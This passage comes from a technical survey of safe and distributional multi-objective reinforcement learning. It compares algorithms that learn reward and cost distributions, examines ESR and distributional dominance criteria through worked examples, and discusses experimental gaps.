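These are mean costs, so they don't show how bad the worst episodes were. Even a policy with no violations in 300 independent episodes could have a violation rate of up to 1% at 95% confidence.

None of these six algorithms represents the joint return distribution:

| Algorithm | What it learns about reward and cost | What guides the policy |
|---|---|---|
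| WCSAC | expected reward, marginal distribution of cost | expected reward and CVaR of cost |
| SDPO | two or more marginal distributions | expected reward and a chosen measure of each cost |
| CDMPO | two marginal distributions | the two means |
| Quantile method of Enwerem and colleagues | distribution of task cost, separate distribution of single-step violation costs | expected task cost, with a CVaR penalty in the training loss |
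| PLS | two expected values | the two expected values and their uncertainty |
| JointSAC | one combined expected value, plus a safety value | the combined value |

A learner with both marginals, such as SDPO, could still limit the CVaR of net loss with the worst-case bound described earlier, but it would reject some safe policies.

### Choosing without fixed weights

Users often can't say in advance how much reward an accident is worth. A program can then remove the policies that no user in some broad class would choose, and leave the final choice to the user. The usual method is Pareto dominance, where one vector dominates another if it is at least as good in every component and better in at least one. Pareto dominance on expected returns cannot separate A from B, because their means are equal. It can also remove policies that some users would want, since a user who runs a policy only once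 cares about more than its mean return.

Hayes and colleagues compare joint distributions instead. Let every component be something to maximise, so that cost enters with a minus sign, and let

F_X(v) = P(X₁ ≤ v₁ and X₂ ≤ v₂).

Policy X has expected-scalarised-returns dominance, or ESR dominance, over policy Y if F_X(v) ≤ F_Y(v) for every v, with strict inequality for at least one v. For policies A and B, it is enough to check four points:

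| Point v (reward, −cost) | F for policy A | F for policy B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −20) | 0.1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (10, −20) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (10, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Policies A and B each fail in 10% of runs and cause harm in 10% of runs, but under A failure and harm always occur together, so B dominates A.

Some users should still prefer A. The theorem behind the definition covers only increasing utilities whose cross-derivative ∂²u/∂v₁∂v₂ is zero or negative, which means that an improvement in one component is worth no more when the other is already high. A user who only wants to avoid a net loss has such a utility and prefers B, because the expected net loss is 2 under A and 1 under B. The theorem does not cover a user whose utility is 1 for a success without harm and 0 otherwise, and this user prefers A. The paper's definitions refer to all increasing utilities, which is broader than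 the theorem supports.

Hayes and colleagues offer a second test, which they treat as interchangeable with the first. For every point v, X must be at least as likely as Y to Pareto-dominate v, and for some v it must be more likely. At v = (5, −10) this probability is 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, but at v = (0, −20) it is 0.9 for A and 1 for B. Neither policy dominates the other under this test, so the two tests give different results. When the marginals are equal, lowering the probability that both components are poor lowers the probability that both are good by the same amount, so a change that helps a policy on one test hurts it on the other.

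The experiments cover one-step problems with known answers. In one problem with five options, comparing means leaves only one option, but ESR dominance leaves two. The extra option has lower means, but it never gives less than 2 on the first objective, whereas the option with the best means gives 0 in 40% of cases.

*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter relation. X distributionally dominates Y if F_X(v) ≤ F_Y(v) for every v and at least one marginal distribution of X is strictly better than that of Y, meaning that its cumulative probability is never higher and is lower somewhere. A and B have equal marginals, so neither dominates the other. If they are the only candidates, both stay in the distributional undominated set, which contains every policy that no other policy distributionally dominates.

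A smaller set also excludes policies that are dominated by a mixture of other policies. A and B are both in this set too, because any mixture of them has the same marginals.

Keeping both A and B suits a user who wants clean successes, but the theory does not guarantee that the program will keep the option this user prefers. If each success under B earned 10.1 instead of 10, B would distributionally dominate A, and the program would discard A. The user would still prefer A because it produces clean successes in 90% of runs, compared with 80% for B. Like ESR dominance, the guarantee covers only utilities with a cross-derivative of at most zero. This excludes the product of two objectives, which Röpke and colleagues use to motivate their method, because its cross-derivative is 1.

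Pruning by dominance avoids the contradiction in the blocked corridor example. Adding a reward, discounting and mixing over next states all preserve dominance, so a program can discard dominated options at each state. At the blockage, neither the detour nor squeezing past dominates the other, so the program keeps both. It can then compare the complete plans at the start, where CVaR favours squeezing past. The agent must follow that plan when it reaches the blockage.

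The drawback is the number of options. If an action has two possible next states with 20 undominated distributions each, one update creates 400 combinations. Röpke and colleagues' learning algorithm, DIMOQ, therefore rounds the distributions and merges similar ones. On random problems with only 15 states, four actions and seven steps, it took 17 hours on average and returned 639 policies. About half of them survived the mixture test, and only about 3% had undominated means. A person would struggle to choose from several hundred policies without help.

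Estimation errors are another problem, because dominance must hold at every point. Suppose policy A is better than policy B except that A causes a very severe harm in one run out of 1,000. Neither policy dominates the other under the true distributions. But if the critic's estimate leaves out the harm, A appears to dominate, and the program discards B, which does not cause the harm.

Other distributional methods avoid large sets by requiring more information. Röpke and colleagues mention tree-search and actor-critic algorithms that learn one policy for a known non-linear utility. Among the methods from 2026 covered in earlier sections, Momba needs a set of linear weights, and the Knothe–Rosenblatt method needs a risk measure.

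### Whether a better joint estimate improves behaviour

If one of an agent's actions has the outcomes of A and another has those of B, separate critics cannot distinguish the two actions. If the goal is success without harm, an agent that picks between them at random achieves it in 85% of runs, while an agent with an accurate joint critic achieves it in 90%. There is little evidence on how often real tasks offer such choices.

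The most direct test is still the 2021 maze experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which a joint model improved behaviour under an objective that depends on which reward values occur together. But the maze had three rewards rather than a reward and a rare harm.

On Haußmann and Kandemir's rare-event chain, better estimates of a harm's probability lead to better decisions under a cap on harm. However, harm on that chain also sharply lowers the first return, so that return's marginal distribution is enough to identify the harm. Scores from Atari games (MD3QN and the sliced critics), simulated robots (SVDRL) and multi-objective control (Momba) reflect average returns, which do not depend on how the returns are paired.

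None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here compares a joint reward–cost critic with separate critics under a joint-risk objective. A fair comparison would give both the same data and similar networks, and would use a task in which the agent's actions can change how reward and cost depend on each other. It should also include a scalar learner trained directly on the chosen objective. If that objective is success without harm, the learner needs only a state flag that records past harm and a reward of 1 at the end of each episode that succeeds without harm. This learner might do as well as the joint critic, whose advantage would then be that it can estimate quantities that were not specified before training.
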